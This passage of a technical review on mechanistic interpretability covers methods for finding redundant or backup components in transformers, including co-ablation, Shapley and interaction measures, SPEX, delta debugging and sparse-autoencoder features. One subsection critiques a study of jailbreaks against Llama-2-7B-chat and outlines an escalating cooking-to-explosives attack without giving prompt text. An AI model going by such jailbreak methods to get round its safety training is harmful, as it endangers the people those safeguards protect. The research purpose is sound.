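The first was the freezing test they had used on the documented backups. They removed the name movers and fixed the selected heads' outputs at their values from the intact model.

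The completeness test checks whether a circuit responds to damage as the full model does. The researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with averages, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting drop in the margin with the drop in the full model. The difference between the two drops would be zero for a complete circuit, but it was 0.47 for the circuit without backups.

The knockout test removed the name movers and the selected heads together, then compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. It also used KL divergence to measure how much the removals changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

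| Heads selected by | Margin lost when frozen | Remaining completeness gap | Difference in margin from the documented knockout | Disturbance to unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Effect with name movers removed | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.47 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Documented list | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |

The freezing result is good evidence that the selected heads respond to the removal, and they account for more of the repair than the documented backups do. But the random comparison is too easy to beat. Only heads in layers 10 and 11 can react to the loss of the name movers, and just 23 of the 141 candidates are in those layers. A random set of eight contains one or two of them on average, so freezing the rest of the set cannot have any effect. Random sets drawn from layers 10 and 11 would be a fairer control.

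Freezing also cannot distinguish a head that takes over the job from one that, like a copy-suppressing head, suppresses the right answer less than before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model. On the IOI task, the seven reachable heads that follow its proposed law for the response to an intervention are all what it calls counterweights. If the paper is right, growth can identify the heads involved in compensation without showing that the model keeps a spare mechanism.

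The completeness gap is a less reliable guide. Adding heads chosen only by their effect after the removal narrowed the gap more than adding heads chosen by growth, even though the former matched the documented list less well and freezing them did almost nothing. The gap is the difference between two numbers, and adding the wrong heads can bring them closer by coincidence. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the gap falls from 0.75 to 0.21 in the paper's abstract but from 0.47 to 0.24 in its detailed results.

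The knockout does not closely match the documented one on the margin, although Gong and colleagues say it does. The difference of 0.99 is large, since removing all eleven documented heads lowers the margin by only 1.30 and random heads gave a difference of 1.24. The predicted probabilities agree better, with a KL divergence from the documented knockout of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

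### Other mechanisms and models

Only the IOI task has a documented list of backup heads, so elsewhere Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly. They removed a primary set, froze one candidate at a time, and recorded any further loss. They did this with name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads, and heads that detect repeated tokens. On new prompts, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair was positive in eleven of twelve sets of results, but it averaged only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201).

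A correlation that low is of little use for choosing individual heads. It may be low partly because the two quantities differ. A head that comes before the removed set cannot change its output in response, so its measured repair is zero. Removing that head can still matter more than it did when the set was intact, because later layers may use its output differently.

The researchers also looked for backups of induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In all eight, removing the heads that conditional co-ablation selected, along with the primaries, did more damage than removing random heads. The researchers then made a harder comparison, with each model's next-strongest induction heads, which a tester could find without this method. Removing the selected heads did more damage in five of the eight models.

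The results varied widely between models. In the earlier version's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, removing the primaries lowered the log probability of the right token by 1.02. Also removing the heads selected by growth increased the drop to 5.85, while removing the next induction heads instead increased it to 1.98. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, the next induction heads had the larger effect, with a drop of 12.34 compared with 3.84 for the heads selected by growth. When a mechanism consists of many similar heads, looking for more of the same kind may work as well as looking for heads that grow.

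On the greater-than task, the method found no convincing backups. The selected heads did not change their output after the removal, and removing them did about as little damage as removing random heads. A trial with slices of MLP layers gave an effect of 0.176, compared with 0.115 ± 0.094 for random slices. Gong and colleagues conclude that the task involves little self-repair. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing MLP layers 1 and 2 together did more damage than their separate effects predicted, so there may be some redundancy that these slices were too small or too arbitrarily cut to reveal.

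### Choosing the starting set

Conditional co-ablation extends a mechanism that the tester has already partly found, and it works badly from a poor start. The earlier version of the paper tried several starting sets on the IOI task:

| Starting set | AUC |
|---|---|
| One documented name mover | 0.80 |
| Two documented name movers | 0.93 |
| Three documented name movers | 0.91 |
| Three heads chosen by gradients | 0.46 |
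| Three heads with the largest effects when removed alone | 0.31 |

Self-repair causes part of this difficulty. It hides the importance of both the primaries and their backups, so the usual methods tend to produce the wrong starting set.

Gong and colleagues also began with the top three heads from three automatic circuit-finding methods and added the four best candidates by growth. Removing all seven roughly doubled the damage, but so did adding the next four heads from the original method's ranking instead. None of the four heads chosen by growth was a documented backup.

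Even with the right starting set, a tester has to check the top candidates. In the earlier version, only four of the top ten were documented backups. That version's formula favors components that already have large effects, because variance grows with the square of the effect. An effect that grows from 10 to 10.5 adds 10.25 to its square, while one that grows from 0 to 2 adds only 4. This may be why the top ten included head 1.10, which pays almost no attention to the right name and is in too early a layer to respond to the removal.

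To remove such heads, the researchers applied two checks. They kept a candidate only if its output became at least 5% stronger after the removal and removing the candidate as well then lowered the margin. Three of the top ten passed, all of them documented backups. The checks also rejected head 11.2, a documented backup, because removing it raised the margin slightly. The checks are therefore useful for confirming a candidate but too strict for ruling one out.

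### Backups that hide each other

A single round can miss every backup when a primary has more than one. Suppose any one of three heads can produce a behavior and the tester knows only one of them. After the tester removes it, either of the other two can still produce the behavior alone, so removing just one of them has no effect and both have a growth of zero. If the tester starts by removing two of the heads, the third has a growth of 1. This is a good reason to include as many known primaries as possible.

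Backups can also form a chain, in which X replaces the primary and Y replaces X. If Y compensates for only part of the loss of X, the tester will find X in the first round. The tester can then add X to the primary set and repeat the search, which takes about N more passes because the effects in the intact model are already known. If Y compensates fully, removing X does no harm, so the tester misses X in the first round and has nothing to add for the next.

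No published experiment appears to have used repeated rounds to search for a second line of backups. The IOI circuit would be a natural place to try, because about half of the margin remains after all eleven name movers and backups are removed.

The closest evidence comes from a pruning experiment in the earlier version of the paper. The researchers repeatedly removed the least important head and remeasured all the remaining ones. Removing half of the heads in Qwen-2.5-7B this way raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 16 to 54. Ranking the heads only once and removing the bottom half raised it to 91. The importance of the remaining heads evidently changes as others are removed, although this procedure is designed to find heads that are safe to remove, not hidden backups.

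A tester can catch some chains by also recording which components change their output when the primaries are removed. On the IOI task, the outputs of the documented backups became 15% stronger on average, while those of random heads did not change. This method would reveal X even if Y made removing X harmless. It would miss two backups that were already working at full strength in the intact model, so the tester has to remove candidates in groups to find those.

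## Searching when no part of the mechanism is known

Conditional co-ablation needs a starting set. Without one, a tester must search through groups of components, and there are far too many to test all of them. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 3.8 trillion groups of eight. Testing every group of eight would take about 119 years at a thousand groups a second.

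Faster searches exist, but each relies on an assumption about how components combine, and a mechanism that violates the assumption can go undetected.

### A score for every subset

We can treat the model as a function v on subsets of its components, where v(S) is the average score on the test prompts after removing every component outside S. The earlier removal effect D(R) is the full set's score minus the score after removing R. With 144 heads, v has about 2 × 10⁴³ values, and a search can measure perhaps a few thousand of them.

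Shapley values depend on what replaces a removed component. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among a model's inputs. They find that in methods based on Shapley values, the most consequential choice is often how to define an input's absence. The same caution applies when the components are attention heads or neurons.

Suppose a tester removes all n components and restores them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of component i is the average rise in the score when i returns, over all possible orders:

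Shapley(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] × |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The Banzhaf value averages the same rises but gives every subset equal weight:

Banzhaf(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

In the mechanism where any two of four parts suffice, restoring a part raises the score from 0 to 1 only when exactly one of the other three is present. In a random order, this happens when the part comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The other three parts form eight subsets, three of which contain exactly one part, so the Banzhaf value is 3/8. Removing one part from the intact network, or restoring one part when all four were missing, did not change the score. Both averages are positive because they include networks in which two of the other three parts are missing.

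Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf value shows that the four parts work together. Four independent parts that each add 1/4 also have Shapley values of 1/4. With two parts, each has Shapley and Banzhaf values of 1/2 whether either part is enough on its own or both are needed. A tester has to measure the interactions between parts to tell these cases apart.

The Möbius interaction of a group T is the part of v(T) that its smaller subgroups do not account for:

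M(T) = v(T) − Σ M(U), summed over all U that are smaller subsets of T.

For the two-of-four mechanism, M is 0 for single parts and 1 for pairs. A triple scores 1 but contains three pairs, so its interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. For all four parts, the interaction is 1 − 6 + 8 = 3. These interactions are calculated by adding parts to an empty network, whereas those in earlier sections were calculated by removing parts from the intact network, which is why removing a pair from this mechanism gave an interaction of 0.

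The Fourier coefficient of T compares subsets that contain an even number of T's members with subsets that contain an odd number:

F(T) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S) / 2ⁿ, summed over all subsets S.

For a single component, F is −1/2 times the Banzhaf value. The table gives all four measures for five small mechanisms. The last two columns list values for groups of one component, two components and so on.

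| Mechanism | Shapley, each part | Banzhaf, each part | Möbius interactions | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, −1 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| Both of two parts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | −1/4, 1/4 |
| Four parts add 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | −1/8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Any two of four parts | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0, 1, −2, 3 | −3/16, −1/16, 1/16, 3/16 |
| An odd number of three parts | 1/3 | 0 | 1, −2, 4 | 0, 0, −1/2 |

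The last mechanism has three parts and is on only when exactly one or all three are present. Restoring a part turns the mechanism on if an even number of the other two are present and off if an odd number are. The other two parts form four subsets, two with an even number of parts and two with an odd number, so these effects cancel and each part's Banzhaf value is zero.

A linear fit also finds nothing here. Suppose a tester scores many random half-masks, each of which keeps every component with probability 1/2. A linear model fitted to the results gives each component a weight that estimates its Banzhaf value, which is the average score with the component present minus the average score with it absent. Here the positive and negative effects cancel, so that value is zero. The Shapley value is not zero because it weights the subsets differently. If the parts are restored in random order, each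 is equally likely to come first, second or third, and restoring it changes the score by +1, −1 or +1 respectively, for an average of 1/3.

Removing any one part from the intact model switches this mechanism off, so single removals detect it easily and are worth running first. A mechanism that is on unless exactly two of its four parts are present is harder to detect. Removing one part from the intact model or restoring one part to the empty network has no effect, and each part's Shapley and Banzhaf values are zero, yet removing any two parts switches the behavior off. Training may seldom produce such a mechanism, but it is a useful test case for a search method.

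### Sampling Shapley values

An early attempt to use these ideas on a large network came from Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*. They studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that each look for one pattern across an image). Their basic procedure has three steps:

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
2. Starting from the intact network, remove them one by one in that order, replacing each filter's output with its average, and record how much accuracy falls at each step.
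3. Repeat with new orders and average the falls for each filter.

For 144 heads, each order takes 144 runs. A run is one pass through all the test prompts with a chosen set of components removed. A thousand orders would take 144,000 runs and would estimate the value of a part in the two-of-four mechanism as 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.014.

Ghorbani and Zou used two shortcuts that each cut computation about tenfold. They stopped removing filters once the network's performance had collapsed and counted the remaining contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000.

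Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These results show that a few filters are critical, but some or all of them could be critical on their own, so the results don't show that the method found anything single removals would miss.

Ghorbani and Zou say that their formula accounts for two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, but do harm when only one is present. The formula does include all of these cases, but averaging them can hide the interaction. If the score is the same with both neurons as with neither, and equally lower with either one alone, then restoring one neuron lowers the score and restoring the other afterward raises it by the same amount. Averaged over both orders, each neuron has a Shapley value of zero.

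### Looking for interactions with SPEX and ProxySPEX

A tester can search directly for large interactions instead of scoring individual components. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for the inputs of language models. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as a pair, whereas methods that score one word at a time treat them as two positive words. The algorithm needs only a score for each mask, so a tester can apply it unchanged to heads or neurons.

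SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients because they tolerate noise well. Calculating the Möbius interaction of eight components means adding and subtracting 256 scores, so if the errors are independent, the result has 16 times the error of a single score. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its error shrinks as the number of runs grows.

The search works in four steps:

1. Choose eight random sets of components. Each of the 256 possible selections from these sets defines a mask, which keeps a component if an odd number of the selected sets contain it.
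2. Run the model with every mask and apply a Fourier transform to the 256 scores. This sorts the coefficients of all possible groups into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, most of them will have a bin to themselves.
3. Repeat the runs with certain components flipped in every mask, so that kept components are removed and removed ones are kept. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped components, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group's members. The flips follow an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy transmissions, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
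4. Carry out the first three steps with three independent choices of sets. Subtract each coefficient identified in one from the bins of the others, and look again for bins that now contain a single large coefficient.

This takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs, where 5 is roughly the size of the largest group the settings allow for. For n = 144 heads, that is about 27,500 runs.

SPEX can find the odd-number mechanism, whose only large coefficient, apart from the overall average, is the one for all three parts together. It works badly when there are many large interactions or when the groups are big. For example, a mechanism that needs all eight of its parts spreads its effect over 256 coefficients, each only 1/256 in size.

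Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They replace the designed masks with random ones and train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one:

1. Run the model with random half-masks and record the scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree predicts the score by asking a series of questions about which components are present.
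3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which requires no further runs of the original model, and keep the largest. In tests on movie reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were enough.
4. If it improves the predictions, refit those coefficients to the recorded scores.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks. For 144 heads, that would be about 2,100 to 8,300.

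The saving depends on large interactions containing smaller ones that are detectable on their own. A tree first splits on a component that improves the prediction by itself, then on a second that helps given the first. This works for the two-of-four mechanism, because knowing whether one part is present changes the expected score by 3/8. For the odd-number mechanism, the expected score is 1/2 after a split on any one part, and still 1/2 after a split on a second. Only the third split improves the prediction, so the first two parts would have to be picked by chance from among all the components.

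ProxySPEX fails when a mechanism is purely joint, meaning that its smaller subgroups have no visible effects. Butler and colleagues simulated this case with ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller interactions, and ProxySPEX's trees performed poorly.

Butler and colleagues tested how often real interactions contain smaller ones. They used SPEX to recover the interactions in samples from the review and caption tasks, then checked every group formed by dropping one member from each large interaction. On average, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had large coefficients. However, the components in this test were words and image patches, and the researchers did not repeat it on attention heads. Words that matter in combination may usually matter separately too, but redundancy inside a network might follow a different pattern.

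The ProxySPEX paper applied its method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. It searched three blocks of three layers separately, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, so each search covered 96 heads. Each search zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Testing one subset took about 1.7 seconds on a single H100 GPU, so each block took about two and a half hours.

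Butler and colleagues then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep when pruning many of them. On the remaining 111 questions, the resulting models were more accurate than both models pruned with a linear fit and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers.

The pruning result is good evidence that interactions between heads carry useful information. The result about layers is harder to interpret. The experiment measured only accuracy, which can make additive contributions look joint. The researchers also scaled up each layer's output to make up for its missing heads. This made one head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer they had kept, which creates interactions within layers even if the heads are otherwise independent. But they applied the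 scaling at every depth, so it alone does not explain the increase in deeper layers.

Searching only three neighboring layers would also miss a mechanism that joins a head in the middle of the model to one near the end. At the same time per run, searching all 1,024 heads with 8 × n × log₂(n) masks would take about 39 hours. A larger problem is that removing half of the heads in every layer might leave the model unable to do the task at all. Removing fewer heads at a time keeps the model working but weakens the signal. In the two-of-four mechanism, removing each part with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2 reduces a part's average effect from 0.375 to 0.027.

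### Halving the set of suspects

Programmers have a similar problem when a program that worked yesterday fails today and thousands of changes separate the two versions. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, which applies some of the changes, checks whether the program still fails, and uses the result to narrow the search. QuickXplain (2004) is a related algorithm.

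To apply this to a network, the tester sets a threshold for when a behavior counts as gone. Removing every component destroys the behavior, and removing none leaves it intact. The search shrinks the full set until it reaches a minimal breaking set. Removing this set destroys the behavior, but removing any smaller part of it does not. If the set has several members and each member's own effect is below the threshold e, the set is a joint mechanism.

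Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, gives an example with eight elements that translates directly. Suppose a behavior disappears if components 3, 4 and 7 are all missing, or if 4, 5 and 8 are. QuickXplain finds one of these groups in nine tests:

| Components removed | Behavior gone? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | The group needs a member from 5–8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | It needs 7 or 8 |
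| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | 7 is a member, and 8 is unnecessary |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | Yes | 5 and 6 are unnecessary |
| 7 | No | It needs a member from 1–4 |
| 1, 2, 7 | No | It needs 3 or 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | No | 4 is a member |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | No | 3 is a member |
| 3, 4, 7 | Yes | 1 and 2 are unnecessary |

Repeated halving locates one member in about log₂(n) tests. For 144 heads, that is about 7.2 tests per member, so finding a group of eight whose joint removal breaks the behavior can take about 57 tests. The same method can look for a small group that maintains the behavior when everything else is removed. In the two-of-four mechanism, the first search returns three parts and the second returns two.

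Each search returns only one group, so in the example the search misses the group 4, 5 and 8. A tester can look for other groups by shuffling the components and searching again, and 100 searches of 57 tests each would still take fewer tests than a large run of ProxySPEX. Any component that breaks the behavior by itself should stay in place throughout, or the search may return only that component.

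A minimal breaking set can also be large. If a behavior depends on many small independent contributions, the search may return 40 heads whose separate effects merely add up to enough damage to break it. The tester has to compare the group with its members and with matched random groups, as for any other candidate.

The guarantee holds only if the test is monotone, meaning that once removing a set of components destroys the behavior, removing more never brings it back. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives containing an odd number of elements as an example of a property that is not monotone. The IOI circuit also gives reason to doubt that this condition holds, since removing all of GPT-2 small's heads does less damage than removing 26 of them.

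When the assumption fails, the search can discard the components it is meant to find. Suppose removing head A destroys a behavior, but removing head B as well restores it because B was suppressing the behavior. A test that removes both heads shows no loss, so the search rules out both without testing A alone. The tester can't tell from the result that anything was missed.

Checking the final group catches some errors. One run confirms that removing the group destroys the behavior, and restoring its members one at a time shows whether each is necessary. Neither check reveals a group the search discarded. Cleve and Zeller's version of delta debugging does not require monotonicity, but without it the method guarantees only that no single member can be dropped from the result. In the worst case, it takes n² + 3n tests, or 21,168 for 144 heads.

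A further difficulty with large programs is that most combinations of changes may not work well enough to test. This was the case for a new version of the GNU debugger, whose 178,000 changed lines were divided into 8,721 separate changes. The search took 470 tests to find the change responsible. Grouping the changes by file and directory reduced this to 289 tests, and grouping them by function reduced it to 97.

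Similarly, a network with 72 heads removed may produce nonsense, so testers can treat a result as unresolved when the loss on ordinary text rises too much. Grouping heads that write similar outputs may also help, as grouping by function did for the debugger.

### Learned masks and corrected gradients

A search can use gradients to adjust all the components at once. A learned mask gives each component a strength between 0 (removed) and 1 (fully present). Training adjusts these strengths to preserve the behavior while keeping as few components as possible.

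Mask training avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients. When any two of four parts are enough to produce the behavior, the gradient for each is almost zero while all four are at full strength. Mask training also penalizes every component it keeps, so it weakens all four until the behavior begins to fail, at which point the gradients become informative. The same penalty then tends to eliminate the spare parts, so the final mask may contain only two of the four. A tester looking for backups should instead train the mask to destroy the behavior with as few removals as possible, which here means removing three of the four parts.

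Attribution patching is cheaper still. It estimates the effect of replacing every component separately, using two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, far too many to test one by one. Their improved method, AtP*, corrects two common errors:

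- Attention weights can be saturated, which means that a small change to a head's inputs barely affects them although a large change would. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.
- A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effects through later layers, so a small error in either estimate makes the component look unimportant. AtP* recalculates the gradients once for each layer with that layer's contribution blocked, then averages the sizes of the results.

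*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) screens all heads with attribution patching, flags unreliable estimates, and corrects only those, using second derivatives.

These corrections bring the estimates closer to the true effect of replacing one component. For a perfect duplicate, that effect is zero, so a better estimate does not help find it. Blocking layers may expose some backups, because it also stops later components from compensating. As a further check, Kramár and colleagues replace random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to set an upper limit on the effect of any component that AtP* missed. The limit is valid only if effects are roughly additive, so it cannot rule out a joint mechanism.

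Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, try to estimate joint effects instead. Their method, GIM, deals with a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so if it divides its attention equally between two tokens that supply the same information, suppressing either token shifts the weight to the other. The output changes only when both are suppressed, so the gradient for each is zero.

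GIM calculates the gradient as if the head had spread its attention more evenly. If a third token with different information normally receives 0.1% of the attention, GIM's usual setting raises this to about 2.2%. In this calculation, shifting attention away from one of the duplicates changes the output, so the gradient is no longer close to zero. GIM also holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed and corrects double counting when the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same component.

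Edin and colleagues found this kind of self-repair in every input they examined. Suppressing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of suppressing each alone. GIM averaged 2.13 on a benchmark that measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve a behavior, compared with 1.56 for the next-best gradient method that they ran on every task.

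That benchmark is a weak test of whether GIM finds hidden backups. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, testing each connection separately scored 2.30, slightly better than GIM's 2.24. In a related task that ranks input words, leaving out the attention correction usually changed the results less than leaving out either of the other two corrections. GIM also assumes that a change to one attention score affects all the scores that could compensate for it, which is not always true. The attention correction does not address backups in other heads.

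### Choosing a search

Halving takes few enough runs to try first, with several shuffled orders. Random masks are a useful second search because they can find components that halving discards when opposing effects cancel. Halving can also find groups that random masks rarely test, since a random half-mask removes all eight members of a redundant group only once in 256 runs on average.

The costs below are for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Gradient methods need the stated number of passes for every pair of prompts.

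| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing every pair | 10,296 runs | Two removals are enough to show an effect | Any-two-of-four mechanisms and larger redundant groups |
| Sampled Shapley values | 144,000 runs for 1,000 orders | A component's contributions do not cancel on average | Which components work together |
| SPEX | About 27,500 runs | There are few large interactions, mostly among five components or fewer | Large groups and numerous interactions |
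| ProxySPEX | About 2,100–8,300 runs | Large interactions contain visible smaller ones | Purely joint mechanisms |
| Halving | About 57 runs for a group of eight | Removing more components never restores the behavior | Components that offset one another, and other groups besides the one it returns |
| Learned mask | One training run | Gradients become informative as components weaken | Spare parts, if the mask preserves the behavior |
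| AtP* | Fewer than 4 forward and about 13 backward passes | The effect of one component is a good guide to its importance | Components that are truly inert alone |
| GIM | 2 forward passes and 1 modified backward pass | Competing attention scores change together | Backups in other heads |

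## Testing groups of features and directions

Whether a behavior counts as joint can depend on how the network is divided into components. Suppose a network stores a quantity z by adding 0.1z to the activity of each of 100 neurons, and the next layer recovers z by multiplying each neuron's activity by 0.1 and adding the results. Removing one neuron lowers the recovered value by only 1%, so all 100 may be individually inert. But together the neurons define one direction in the space of possible activity, and removing the activity along that direction eliminates z.

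Attention heads can share a mechanism in the same way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer with four layers of six heads. In one layer, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others attended to it less strongly. When the researchers removed one piece of the layer's weights that ran through all six heads, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Testing the heads one at a time would have shown one strong head and several weak ones, but would not have shown that they relied on the same piece of the weights.

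### Split, absorbed and missing features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide better units to test than neurons or heads. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that the features these autoencoders find are only estimates. Some autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. So a feature with a convincing label may not be a unit the network uses.

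Feature splitting is a common fault in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models this as a parent feature whose children all write in the parent's direction but are active on separate inputs. If 20 children divide the parent's inputs equally, removing one child has the parent's full effect on the inputs where that child is active, but only a twentieth of that effect on average across all the parent's inputs. The children don't interact, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A tester can detect splitting by measuring each feature only on inputs that activate it, or by grouping features that write in similar directions.

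Absorption is harder to notice. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), an autoencoder learns one feature for India and another for Asia, but the Asia feature doesn't activate when the text mentions India. The India feature then carries the information about Asia too. Removing the Asia feature has no effect on sentences about India, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of Asia in those sentences.

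An autoencoder also fails to capture some of the activity altogether. Apart from a constant, the activity h at a token is

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + error,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is the direction it writes in. If a mechanism lies in the error, removing every feature leaves it intact. To check, a tester can remove all the features while keeping the error, then remove the error while keeping all the features. The usual software for editing features does one of two things: it subtracts the chosen features from h, which keeps the error, or it substitutes the edited sum for h, which discards it. In the second case, the comparison run must discard the error too, or the damage from a poor reconstruction will look like an effect of the features.

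### Modules of features that activate together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features by when they were active. They used Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters, and autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For a prompt such as one asking for the capital of China, they built modules in four steps:

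1. Keep every feature that is among the five strongest in its layer at any token.
2. Link two features in neighboring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens has a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and any left without links.
4. Treat each remaining connected set as a module.

Usually, only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect when removed. On one prompt, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% before removal. Without the China module, its top answers were other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the module for capital cities, it no longer strongly favored any city, and "China" and "Beijing" each had about 6–7%.

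Deng and colleagues then removed one module and amplified another. Replacing the China module with one for Nigeria made the model answer "English" when asked about China's language. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the intended wrong answer.

| Task and method | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole modules | 96% | 93% | 90% |
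| Country facts, strongest single feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, whole modules | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation, whole modules | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that groups of features represent the concepts, and their modules work better than single features. But one feature was enough in most attempts at the country task, so the modules are not joint mechanisms of individually inert parts. A module also perturbs the network more than one feature does, so a stricter test would compare it with other groups of the same size and total strength. The researchers chose the final modules by hand, using different rules for different tasks.

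The method found modules that a keyword search of feature descriptions would have missed. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

However, co-activation finds only some kinds of group. It misses features split from the same parent, because they are active on different inputs, and backups that stay inactive until another feature fails. It can also link features with unrelated functions, since two features that are active only at the same single token are perfectly correlated. Discarding frequently active features excludes some that matter, since removing them made the model's output incoherent. A tester still has to compare each module's effect with the sum of its members' effects and with the effects of matched random groups.

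### A jailbreak that survived feature removal

A failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They paired 30 harmless prompts with attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, and four attacks succeeded. In one, the prompt moved from cooking to chemistry and then to explosives.

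The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For each successful attack, Wagle and colleagues listed the features that became active under attack and had no match in the harmless run. They set the three most active of these to zero, but the model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. They attribute this to effects spread over many features, with redundancy that compensates for the features removed.

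Several other explanations fit the result equally well. The top three features held only about 15% of the total activation of the newly active features. If the rest added their own contributions, the attack could still work without any backup. The researchers also chose features by how active they were, not by how much they affected the output, and they acknowledge that the two can differ.

The mechanism may also lie outside the features examined. The analysis covered the first six of the model's 32 layers, and the transcoders explained only 21% of the variance in one of those layers and 44% in another. An error term made up the difference. Without it, the approximation's predictions diverged far more from the model's, with a KL divergence of 47 rather than 0.001. One of the four attacks supports this explanation more directly. It had only three newly active features, so removing the top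 three removed all of them. The attack still worked, so something other than those features sustained it.

The measurement was coarse as well. Wagle and colleagues generated ten tokens and looked for refusal language, so they would have missed a removal that made refusal more likely but didn't produce one. In one of the successful attacks, the model's response began, "As an engineering consultant, I must point", which is too short to classify with confidence. Four cases are also very few, since a removal that stopped half of all attacks would still have a 1 in 16 chance of failing in all four.

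To show redundancy, the researchers would need to find a larger group whose removal does restore refusal, and then show that its effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects. They mention preliminary signs that other features became more active after the removal, but give no figures. Their other evidence for distributed pathways is a correlation of 0.46 between attack success and how much the strongest paths through the network changed. The correlation fell to 0.21 when they extended the analysis to 16 layers, which they attribute to poor transcoders in the added layers.

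### Swapping a learned subspace

A tester can avoid feature dictionaries by working with directions directly. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of the activity inside the subspace, a swap replaces that part with its value from another input:

new activity = h(target) + P[h(source) − h(target)].

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to swap. The tester first proposes an algorithm with a named intermediate value, such as the carried digit in addition. Gradient descent then searches for a rotation of the activity such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes the model's answer the same way swapping the intermediate value would change the algorithm's answer. Interchange accuracy measures how often the two answers match after a swap.

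This search can find a value that a hundred neurons each encode weakly, whether an autoencoder has split it across features or left it in its reconstruction error. But the tester must guess the algorithm in advance.

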